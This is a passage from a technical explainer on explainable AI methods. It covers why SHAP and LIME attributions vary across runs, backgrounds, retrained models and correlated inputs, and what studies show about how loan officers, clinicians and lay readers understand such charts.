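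A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but for several models on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of the confident predictions varied as much or more. Only 6.7 per cent of people in that dataset had serious payment problems, so a model that confidently predicts repayment may give a risk close to the average. SHAP then has only a small difference to divide among the ten inputs. Small attributions tend to lie close together, so a little noise can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it.

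### Repeatable answers from K-Means

An analyst can make SHAP much more repeatable by summarising the training data with K-Means, which sorts the rows into groups and represents each group by a central point. The software that Hwang and colleagues used rounds each value in a central point to one that occurs in the data, but the combination of values may not match any real applicant.

The repeated runs then agree closely with one another, but often not with an explanation that uses the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs differed from that reference in 89 per cent of comparisons with K-Means, 6 per cent with random rows and 16 per cent with improved sampling. (Results for the neural networks are harder to interpret, because some of the reference runs came from models with slightly different outputs.)

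With a K-Means background, SHAP compares the applicant with 100 composite people, weighted by the size of their groups. Its results can be consistent between runs and may be correct for that comparison. But an officer who wants to know how the applicant differs from the bank's actual past applicants needs a different comparison, and close agreement between runs doesn't reveal the mismatch.

### Retrained models

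Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes. On the two large ones, rerunning SHAP changed them more. Dataset size could plausibly explain the difference, since a few hundred training cases constrain a model less than tens of thousands do, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

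*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a similar problem for 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset. The mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei swapped places in the SHAP importance rankings in 28 per cent of comparisons. Two other closely related measurements did so in 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Publishing one model's ranking as a finding about cancer would therefore be a mistake.

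Noise in the explainer cannot account for all such differences. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, studied logistic regression, for which SHAP always gives the same model the same explanation. Bensmail fitted 10,000 models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. The models covered 100 divisions of the data and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small.

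Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. In LIME explanations averaged over each group, HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised models. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly regularised models and in 87 for weakly regularised models. SHAP explanations also changed with the strength of regularisation.

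Researchers often respond to this disagreement by averaging explanations over many models. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this and reported the 50 highest-ranked genes. The settings they tried largely determined which genes they reported. Bensmail then moved the centre of those settings from strong to weak regularisation and excluded the genes common to all models. The researchers' lists of ten genes for further study shared an average of 2.4 genes, although mean accuracy differed by only 0.06 percentage points.

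Averaging can also produce an explanation that describes none of the models averaged. For 43 of the 50 simulated researchers, the reported panel combined the genes of strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any model they had averaged. In a reconstruction of a published workflow, Bensmail refitted the model on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest refit contained 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged panel, and no gene in the panel appeared in all 20 refits.

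An average over retrained credit models would not explain the refusal to the loan officer, because only one of those models made the recommendation. Retraining still matters if the bank wants to make a general claim, such as that savings are the best predictor of default. It also affects an applicant who reapplies after an update and gets a different reason for the same result.

### Changing how the data represent age

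Engineers often convert exact ages into age bands for reasons unrelated to explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how this affects SHAP and LIME. Patel trained a random forest on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed. In six conditions, the software replaced each exact age with a value representing its band, using three, five or ten bands that either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people. Patel explained the same 120 cases in every condition.

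Patel also reran both methods with exact ages and different random seeds, and used the typical change in the attribution for age between those runs as a noise floor. Someone comparing two ordinary runs could distinguish a change caused by the bands from noise only if it exceeded this floor.

| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which the change for age exceeded the noise floor | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
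| Size of the change relative to the noise floor | 2.4 to 59 times | 0.06 to 3.2 times |
| Lowest median rank correlation with the original explanation | 0.979 | 0.986 |

LIME's attributions were also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than SHAP's. Replacing exact ages with bands changed LIME's attributions by more than its noise floor only with three bands, the coarsest version. Finer bands could still have had a real effect smaller than the floor, because Patel used the same random draws when comparing exact and banded ages but different draws to measure the floor. A user comparing two separate LIME runs would be unable to see such an effect.

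SHAP's noise floor may be too low for everyday use. Patel describes a background of 40 training rows and a new selection of combinations for each repeat, so the floor does not seem to include the effect of drawing new background rows. That effect was the likely source of disagreement on Give Me Some Credit, and including it in the floor would probably have made SHAP's ratios smaller.

SHAP's larger response isn't necessarily a fault. Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, adding age bands in front of a fixed model is equivalent to giving that model a banded age and a banded background. The model receives a different input, and some of the change in attribution correctly reflects that difference, so Patel doesn't conclude that either method is more trustworthy.

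The rankings hardly changed with either method, and the median overlap of the top three inputs was complete in every condition. Hwang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with small changes in attribution but frequent changes in rank. The results are compatible because the order changes only when an attribution moves further than the gap to its neighbour. Someone who reads Patel's charts just for the top three reasons would see no difference, but someone who wants to know how much age counted might see one.

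Ordinary checks on the model would not have revealed the change. The bands changed the predicted class for at most 5.8 per cent of people. Yet between 45 and 94 per cent, depending on the condition, had an unusually large change in SHAP's attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same. LIME's usual measure of fit would not have revealed it either, because its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout. Patel tested one dataset, one input and one type of model, so these percentages may not apply to a bank's credit model.

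### Earlier evidence from films and practitioners

Some years earlier, researchers had seen LIME's explanations change between runs. In *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation* (2021), Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues studied a version of LIME that explains film recommendations by genre. They took the top recommendation for each user, ran the explainer ten times with different seeds and recorded how often the most common genre appeared in each position.

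For a recommender that compares neighbouring items or users, the genre most often ranked first held that place in 88 to 92 per cent of runs, depending on the dataset. The genre most often ranked fifth held its place in only 56 to 58 per cent. The explanations were more consistent for a second recommender, which represents users and films in a shared space. Its figures were 89 to 97 per cent for first place and 78 to 91 per cent for fifth.

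Consistent explanations were not always sensible. On one dataset, the leading genre for the second recommender was the same in 89 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent of explanations the recommended film did not belong to that genre. Both recommenders performed worse than suggesting popular films, so better ones might give different results. Anelli and colleagues advised developers to run the explainer several times when its output varies and to check whether the leading genre fits the film.

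In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the practitioners they interviewed had encountered disagreement between explanation methods in their daily work. In an online study, 86 per cent of responses showed practitioners either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve the disagreement. These figures may not describe current practice, but if SHAP and LIME average the model's behaviour differently, running them more often still won't make them agree.

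### Which remedies remove which variation

The available remedies mostly deal with sampling noise:

| Remedy | What it does to the variation |
|---|---|
| Try every combination of inputs | Removes noise from sampling combinations |
| Use all the training data as background | Removes noise from drawing background rows |
| Use TreeSHAP with its default settings | Removes both kinds of noise, for tree models only |
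| Use larger samples | Reduces the noise from whatever the software samples more of |
| Report repeated runs as a distribution | Removes none of the noise but shows how large it is |

Hwang and colleagues tested some of these remedies. On the Diabetes dataset, KernelSHAP could try all 256 combinations of features, and with the full training data as background, the disagreement rounded to zero. On the German Credit dataset, even with the full background, the top three features still differed in about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs for the neural networks. The remaining disagreement must come from sampling combinations, since every run used the same background rows.

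TreeSHAP would have avoided this noise for the tree models in the study. The researchers used general-purpose versions of SHAP on every model to compare the models on equal terms. A bank that uses boosted trees therefore needn't accept the disagreement they measured for such models. It still has to define what counts as an absent input, and exact values also cause problems when two inputs carry the same information.

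Larger samples help but can require much more computation. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of random background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top threes from 49 to 19 per cent, but it requires 16 times as many predictions from the model. Random error usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so 16 times as many rows should cut it to about a quarter. In the invented loan example, that would reduce the chance of the wrong leading input from 22 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Real datasets also contain applicants whose top reasons are almost tied, and for them even a small error can change the order.

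Better sampling with Compress Then Explain reduced disagreement about the leading input on the Give Me Some Credit dataset but slightly increased it on the two smaller ones.

Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the explanation and reporting the results as a distribution, as in the table for the German Credit applicant. As an example, they suggest treating an input as stable if it ranks in the top three in at least four of five runs. None of the applicant's inputs meets that threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, but reporting the distribution would at least prevent an officer from treating the ranking from one run as settled.

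The software can also improve the estimate by averaging repeated runs. When KernelSHAP tries every combination of features, the average of five runs with 100 background rows each is the same as one run with all 500 rows. Both approaches require the same number of model predictions, but the separate runs also show how much the attributions vary. This works because all five runs explain the same model, whereas averaging over retrained models can create the kind of composite that Bensmail found.

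A bank can deal with retraining by saving the exact version of the model with each decision and explaining that version. To learn whether a reason holds across equally good models, it can also explain several and report each explanation separately. Bensmail proposes checking how much of an averaged list any single model contains. Because explanations can differ between methods or comparison groups, the bank can decide in advance which question the chart should answer, so that nobody picks the most convenient explanation afterwards.

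A distribution is harder to read than a single ranked list, and Hwang and colleagues leave the question of how to present it to non-experts for future research.

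## Two inputs that carry the same information

Even an exact attribution, with no sampling noise, may not show which of two inputs the model used. Suppose a bank holds two records of whether an applicant has missed a payment, its own (x₁) and a credit bureau's (x₂). Each is 1 for a missed payment and 0 otherwise. In the bank's data, the two records always match, and half the applicants have missed a payment. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. The model and the probabilities come from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), but the banking details are fictional.

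For an applicant who has missed a payment, both records are 1 and the model outputs 1. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two records. The split depends on how the software fills in an absent record. Independent filling draws it from all applicants, while conditional filling draws it only from applicants whose other record matches hers.

| Records present | Average output, independent filling | Average output, conditional filling |
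|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x₂ is present and x₁ is absent. Independent filling sets x₁ to 1 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. Conditional filling always sets x₁ to 1 because x₂ is 1.

Each Shapley value averages two rises, one when the record joins first and one when it joins second.

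With independent filling:

- x₁: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- x₂: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

With conditional filling:

- x₁: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25
- x₂: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

Both calculations are exact, so rerunning them would give the same values. Researchers call the first kind of value interventional SHAP and the second conditional SHAP.

### True to the model or true to the data

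*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither kind of value is right in general. The values 0.5 and 0 are true to the model, which doesn't use the bureau's record, while 0.25 and 0.25 are true to the data, because the output can be predicted equally well from either record.

Janzing and colleagues defend independent filling. They treat the model as software whose inputs cause its output and can be set to any values. The reason the two records match in the outside world does not affect what the software does with them. To measure the effect of one input, the analyst should therefore set it and leave the others at their usual distribution, as independent filling does. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation is correct and their conditional definition is the mistake. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from trying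 to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values more accurately.

The model ignores x₂, but x₂ can still get 0.25 despite the null player axiom because the axiom applies to v, the average output for each set of inputs. Under conditional filling, v rises from 0.5 to 1 when x₂ joins first. The method therefore satisfies the axiom for v, but a loan officer cares about which inputs the model uses.

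In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten inputs, yet conditional SHAP gave the other seven non-zero attributions. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a particular characteristic.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest that this property could reveal when a model relies on proxies for a characteristic its developers deliberately left out. Their model of five-year mortality had no access to body mass index, but conditional SHAP still attributed some of its output to body mass index because of correlated inputs such as waist circumference. However, earlier work cited by Patel shows that someone can make a biased model produce a harmless-looking SHAP or LIME chart, so such a chart does not prove that a model is fair.

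In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland argue for conditional filling because they want v(A) to be the best guess of the model's output for someone who knows only the inputs in A. Someone who knows that x₂ is 1 should guess 1, but independent filling ignores this and gives 0.5. Inputs in real data are rarely independent, so Aas and colleagues warn that the usual software can give very wrong explanations.

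They tested this on a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' account activity. For one customer, a group of related inputs raised the predicted risk more than any other group under their version of conditional filling. Under independent filling, the same group lowered it the most, so an adviser would draw opposite conclusions about those inputs from the two charts.

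Aas and colleagues trust their own chart more because their method was more accurate in simulations. Those simulations measured accuracy as closeness to the true conditional values, so they show that the method estimates conditional values well but don't settle whether a bank should want them.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared the two on practical tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of SHAP value. They then set the inputs to their average values one at a time, in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model an input's interventional value is exactly how much the output changes when that input moves from its average to its actual value. The test confirms that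 interventional values describe a linear model well, but it doesn't show how well they describe a more complicated one.

The second task was to find which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. The researchers simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. With this model, conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it spread credit across each group. But interventional SHAP did about as well when they used a model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

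Sundararajan and Najmi show why conditional values are hard to estimate. If no other row in the data shares an applicant's income, debt or any other value, every input gets the same attribution, even one that the model ignores. Software can avoid this by counting similar rows as matches, but the attributions then depend on how similar a row has to be. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still present the two versions as answers to different questions.

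### Applicants who do not exist

To explain the case (1,1), independent filling also has to run the model on (1,0) and (0,1), two combinations that never occur in the bank's data. Let a be the model's output for (1,0) and b its output for (0,1), and suppose the model is right about every real applicant. The interventional attributions are then:

- x₁: (1 + a − b) / 4
- x₂: (1 + b − a) / 4

The model in the example has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives attributions of 0.5 and 0. A model that used only the bureau's record would have a = 0 and b = 1, and the attributions would swap. All such models make identical predictions for every applicant the bank has seen, so the split between the two records depends entirely on outputs for hypothetical applicants whose two records differ. The training data contains no such applicants, and a flexible model could output almost anything for them.

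Conditional filling never evaluates the models on these combinations and gives each record 0.25 for every model, so its values cannot be used to distinguish the models. If a bureau error produced a (1,0) applicant next month, the bank would need to know which record its model follows.

When SHAP fills in missing inputs independently, it may combine an applicant's age of 20 with another person's 25 years in the same job. LIME has a similar problem because it changes inputs separately. Patel notes that if each occupation has its own column, LIME can query the model about a person with two occupations or none.

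Summing the attributions of correlated inputs sometimes avoids the dispute. In the example, the two records together get 0.5 with either method, and "missed payment: 0.5" tells the officer all he needs. Aas and colleagues propose this kind of grouping and use it to reduce their 28 mortgage inputs to 12 groups. Grouping doesn't always work, though, since the contribution that changed sign in their mortgage example was already a group total. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with theory, reporting that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while attributions to groups can succeed.

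If the bank retrains its model, the new version may use the bureau's record instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and also order every pair. Here, a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it can't be the same for both. The bank can avoid this conflict by declaring a tie or by explaining only the model that made the decision. A computer check of the proof rules out errors in its logic, but the assumptions may still not fit a particular bank's data.

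### What should the applicant change?

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would get her accepted next time, and an attribution can mislead her about that even in this example with two records. If the bank corrected an error in its own record, the model's output would change from 1 to 0, but correcting only the bureau's copy would change nothing. Interventional SHAP identifies the bank's record as the one to correct in this case, while conditional SHAP does not distinguish between the two.

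Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline, the reference case that supplies the absent values, to suit the applicant's question. If the reference applicant is the same age as she is, age gets an attribution of zero and the chart covers only things she could change. Changing the baseline changes the question, as changing the background data did earlier. Doctors face the same choice. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) studies it for Integrated Gradients, a related attribution method, and proves that moving the baseline closer to the ideal comparison case gives a tighter upper bound on the attribution's error.

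A well-chosen baseline still doesn't tell her which way to move. Suppose debt is a model's only input, the applicant owes 10,000, and the background is one customer with no debt. Two different models could give these predictions:

| Debt | Predicted risk, model A | Predicted risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9,000 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11,000 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

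With a single input, SHAP attributes the whole difference from the background to it, so debt gets 0.20 in both models. Yet paying off 1,000 would lower her predicted risk in model A and raise it in model B. (Model B is a strange way to assess credit, but a flexible model can learn strange shapes.)

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

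- The attributions satisfy efficiency, so they add up to a required total. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties.
- The input is continuous, and the background includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The kind of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple bends outside it. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

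Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both. The bends outside the neighbourhood adjust the average until the attribution comes out as required. Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether predicted risk rises or falls with debt. Call their chance of recognising a rising model the sensitivity and their chance of recognising a falling model the specificity, each measured on the least favourable model. The theorem states:

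sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss that ignores the chart also reaches 1, so using the chart is not guaranteed to beat guessing. The same is true when deciding whether an input has any effect near the case being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that such values don't justify that conclusion in general, though it may have been correct in that study.

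A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks. They trained ten on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals, and used SHAP, LIME and other local methods to predict the effect of moving an input by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and the other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the total the theorem requires.

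The result also does not apply to linear models, for which attributions do reveal the direction, so it is consistent with the LendingClub test. As stated, it does not cover yes-or-no inputs such as the two payment records either. An applicant could also know the direction without a chart if they knew more about the model, for example that the bank forces predicted risk to rise with debt.

The theorem also doesn't prevent the bank from testing the model directly, by changing the applicant's debt in the file and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many runs this takes if the model's output never changes faster than its input. By that formula, five runs have a 92 per cent chance of detecting whether raising one input by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. For ten inputs that may change together, they estimate about 20,000 runs.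 That is a lot for one applicant, but she can probably change only two or three of the inputs.

The bank could also give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar application that the model would have accepted. This answers her question more directly, but only for the exact case described. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that without some guarantee of stability, such an explanation is not informative about a continuous model in general. If she learns that a debt of 5,000 would have been acceptable, she could reduce hers to 4,900 and still be refused. To give her reliable advice, the bank has to check how the model treats values around the suggested one.

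### Inputs that settle a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva criticise SHAP on different grounds, which apply even when the inputs are independent. They start with the smallest sets of input values that settle a prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that an irrelevant input can have the largest absolute Shapley value.

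A small invented model shows how this can happen. It predicts the number of payments an applicant will miss:

| | Steady job | No steady job |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| No guarantor | 0 | 4 |

All four combinations are equally common, and the applicant has both a guarantor and a steady job. The guarantor alone settles the prediction at 1, so the job is irrelevant. The average prediction is 1.5. It is 1 for applicants with a guarantor and 0.5 for those with a steady job, which gives these Shapley values:

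- Guarantor: ½ × (1 − 1.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0
- Steady job: ½ × (0.5 − 1.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −0.5

The guarantor lowers the average when it is added first and raises it by the same amount when it is added second, so the two effects cancel. An officer who saw this chart would think that the job mattered and the guarantor did not, although the applicant's job makes no difference to the prediction as long as she has a guarantor.

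One reply is that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets measure different things. Shapley values average an input's importance over a neighbourhood, while minimal sufficient sets concern the single case. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) made this argument before the criticism appeared, and treated the two as equally valid perspectives. The critics consider this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). Their practical complaint, put most plainly in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, is that SHAP can mislead people who read its values as relative importance. The complaint is fair for the officer in the example, but it applies to that reading and does not refute the Shapley value mathematically.

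The critics have since narrowed their position. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the choice of v, not to the use of Shapley values. In the guarantor example, v(A) could equal 1 if the inputs in A determine the prediction and 0 if they don't. The guarantor would then get 1 and the job 0, as the critics would want, but the chart would no longer show whether either input raised or lowered the prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still say SHAP lacks rigour and survey logic-based methods that could replace it.

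When a model produces a risk score, few sets of inputs settle the score exactly, so the analyst has to judge relevance by what settles the decision, which depends on the bank's threshold. The earlier applicant had a missed payment, low savings and a large loan. If the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 0.60 or more, the missed payment and low savings together settle the refusal, and the large loan is irrelevant. If it refuses from 0.50, the missed payment and the large loan together also settle it, so the loan becomes relevant. SHAP gives the loan 0.05 in both cases because it explains the risk score, which does not depend on the threshold.

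## What people take from a SHAP or LIME chart

A loan officer who looks at an attribution chart has to interpret its bars, concluding, for example, that the applicant's payment record counted most against her. That may be easier if the chart resembles the explanations people give one another. The computer scientist Tim Miller examined such explanations in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 review of research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that developers of explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

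In Miller's account, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. He calls the alternative the foil, and people often leave it unsaid. They want one or two causes rather than a full list, and a good explainer picks ones that are unusual or that the listener didn't already know. Explaining is also a conversation, in which the listener can object or ask again.

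*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) describes both SHAP and LIME as contrastive because they tell users why the prediction for one case differs from the prediction for an average case. This description fits SHAP better than LIME, whose coefficients describe how the model behaves near the case. But people rarely have an average case in mind as the comparison.

Suppose the refused applicant has a colleague who also has low savings and asked for a large loan, but got it. When she asks why the model recommended refusing her, she probably means why her and not him. The model gives him a risk of 0.30 and her a risk of 0.80, and they differ only in her missed payment. If an analyst uses the colleague as SHAP's background, the missed payment gets the whole difference of 0.50 and the other two signs get 0. The earlier chart, which used a clean application as the background, has three bars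 of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. An analyst can therefore use SHAP to answer a question about a particular foil, if they find out what the foil is before running the software.

A chart can also show only a few causes, but the software picks the ones that contributed most to the model's output. If a loan officer already knew about a missed payment, a colleague explaining the refusal would skip it and mention something else. The software still lists it first, and it can't answer if the officer then asks why savings mattered.

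Miller drew on studies of how people explain things to one another, not studies of people reading SHAP charts. His work gives reasons to expect that readers will have trouble with the charts, but only tests with readers can show whether they do.

### Comprehension tests

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested 46 people with technical backgrounds, most of whom had never used explanation tools. Twenty-four saw LIME charts and 22 saw SHAP charts for a model that sorted Boston apartments into low, medium and high prices. In a trial run, participants had relied on what they already knew about things like crime rates instead of reading the charts. The researchers renamed the five inputs F1 to F5 to prevent this, but that also made the task less like the work of a loan officer, who knows what the inputs mean.

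Participants studied three apartments that the model had classified as low-price, each with its explanation. They answered four questions about each of two new apartments, such as which two inputs influenced the prediction most. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1, and "I do not know" scored 0. The model's confidence was high for one new apartment, while the other lay near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

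| Mean score | Confident prediction | Prediction near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.00 |

SHAP readers scored significantly lower on the prediction near the boundary than on the confident one, while LIME readers' scores did not change significantly. SHAP lost its advantage over LIME near the boundary but was not clearly worse. Each kind of prediction was tested on only one apartment, so something else about the second apartment could have caused the drop.

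Scaling may have contributed to the difficulty. Each SHAP chart used a different scale, so an input could get a long bar even when every contribution was small. Several participants complained that this had misled them. The fault in LIME's charts was that the ranges they used to describe inputs, such as F1 between 0.26 and 0.36, changed between apartments of the same class without explanation.

People were poor judges of how well they had understood. The researchers asked 20 participants which of the two apartments had been harder, and 15 chose the one with the confident prediction. None of those 15 had answered the questions about the other apartment correctly.

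In the next task, participants had to predict the model's output for two apartments that it had misclassified. SHAP readers were right in 15 of 44 attempts and LIME readers in 20 of 48. Random guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time. After the researchers added explanations of other misclassified apartments and of counterfactual cases, correct answers rose to 23 for SHAP and 31 for LIME. Jalali and colleagues credit the extra examples, which would fit Miller's view that people understand through contrasts. But some of the improvement could be practice, because participants were answering the same questions about the same apartments for the second time, and no comparison group did so without the examples.

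### Charts and sentences

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method called Occlusion-1, which resets one input at a time to a baseline value, keeps the others fixed and measures how much the prediction changes. For the loan refusal, with a clean application as the baseline, it would give 0.50 for the missed payment, 0.30 for low savings and 0.10 for the large loan. Each number is the answer to a what-if question, and the researchers expected readers to find such numbers easier to understand, partly because of Miller's work on counterfactuals.

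The predictions came from QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. One fictional patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing, and her estimated risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer was 31.9 per cent. In its text form, the Occlusion-1 explanation listed these changes relative to a healthy woman of 40:

| Input | Change in predicted risk, percentage points |
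|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index | −2.2 |

The changes add up to about 108 points, more than three times the risk they explain. They can exceed that risk because each one assumes that all the patient's other risk factors remain. A reader who takes the changes for shares of a total will badly misread them.

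The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts, and everyone also saw Occlusion-1 explanations, half of them as charts and half as text. Seventy-two per cent of the public and 86 per cent of the students correctly identified the most important input for at least three of four patients. On a new page, they then had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages they had been shown from four descriptions.

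| Estimated chance of picking the correct description | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |
| Random guess | 25% | 25% |

These percentages are converted from the odds that Rago and colleagues report. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, and the difference between the two methods was not significant in either group. A similarly worded statement of the correct meaning had appeared above every explanation.

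The test was scored strictly for SHAP's readers. One of the wrong options, "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", is a fair rough description of a SHAP value if one counts only the risk above the baseline. Experts also describe SHAP values loosely. Bauer and colleagues write that a SHAP value of +500 for an apartment's balcony means that the balcony raises that apartment's predicted price by $500. That is true if a balcony adds the same amount to every apartment's predicted price and none of the comparison apartments has one. In general, removing an input can change the prediction by an amount different from its SHAP value, as with the missed payment.

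Participants also rated how well they understood each explanation, from 0 to 10:

| Mean rating | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Members of the public felt they understood the text better than either chart, and the two charts equally well. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. The students' results support this less clearly, because the students' ratings of the two Occlusion-1 formats hardly differed, and they trusted the Occlusion-1 chart significantly more than the SHAP chart.

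A text version of SHAP would have separated the two influences better. The researchers left it out because they could not see how to make one both faithful to SHAP and readable. They also mention earlier work by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay people preferred visual explanations but misread them more often than text. A bank that chose a format by asking customers which they liked could therefore choose the one they understand less.

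Clinicians did far better in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen nurses and 15 other care providers each assessed eight displays from a tool for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. In all 240, they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result. All 30 preferred the display with SHAP.

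The test that produced the 98 per cent score and Rago and colleagues' test, where participants did little better than guessing, probably measured different kinds of understanding. Picking out the inputs that raised a risk score is much easier than defining the number beside them, and most of Rago and colleagues' participants could also find the most important input. A bedside nurse may need only the easier skill. But Watson and colleagues measured interpretation and opinion, not decisions, and a clinician can read every bar correctly without changing a decision.

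### Liking a chart, understanding it and using it

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), 15 German professionals who treat heart patients compared three explanations of one prediction. The prediction came from a prototype that uses seven laboratory values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. The explanations were a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and an "anchor" (a short rule that stated which values were enough for the prediction). Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first.

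Seven of the 15 were also unclear about what the SHAP values meant, at least at first. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation usually cleared this up, and most then called the chart intuitive and praised its colours, bars and quick overview. Ten liked that it agreed with their own clinical judgement. Such agreement is a reason to find a chart plausible, but it is of little use to a doctor who shares the model's mistake.

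The anchor came closest to Miller's idea that an explanation should select a few causes, since it named only two laboratory values. It ranked last overall, and ten participants thought it too simple or of little added value. "I already knew that," one said. This is consistent with Miller, who also held that explainers should leave out what the listener knows. The result shows that a short explanation still needs the right causes, which differ between a cardiologist and a general practitioner. Some participants thought the anchor would suit a letter to a non-specialist.

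Participants commented on treatment most often in response to the counterfactual table, and some were alarmed. One scenario had a sodium level that a cardiologist called incompatible with life. Another raised haemoglobin, which might tempt someone to give an unnecessary transfusion. Six participants misread the table's three separate scenarios as measurements over time.

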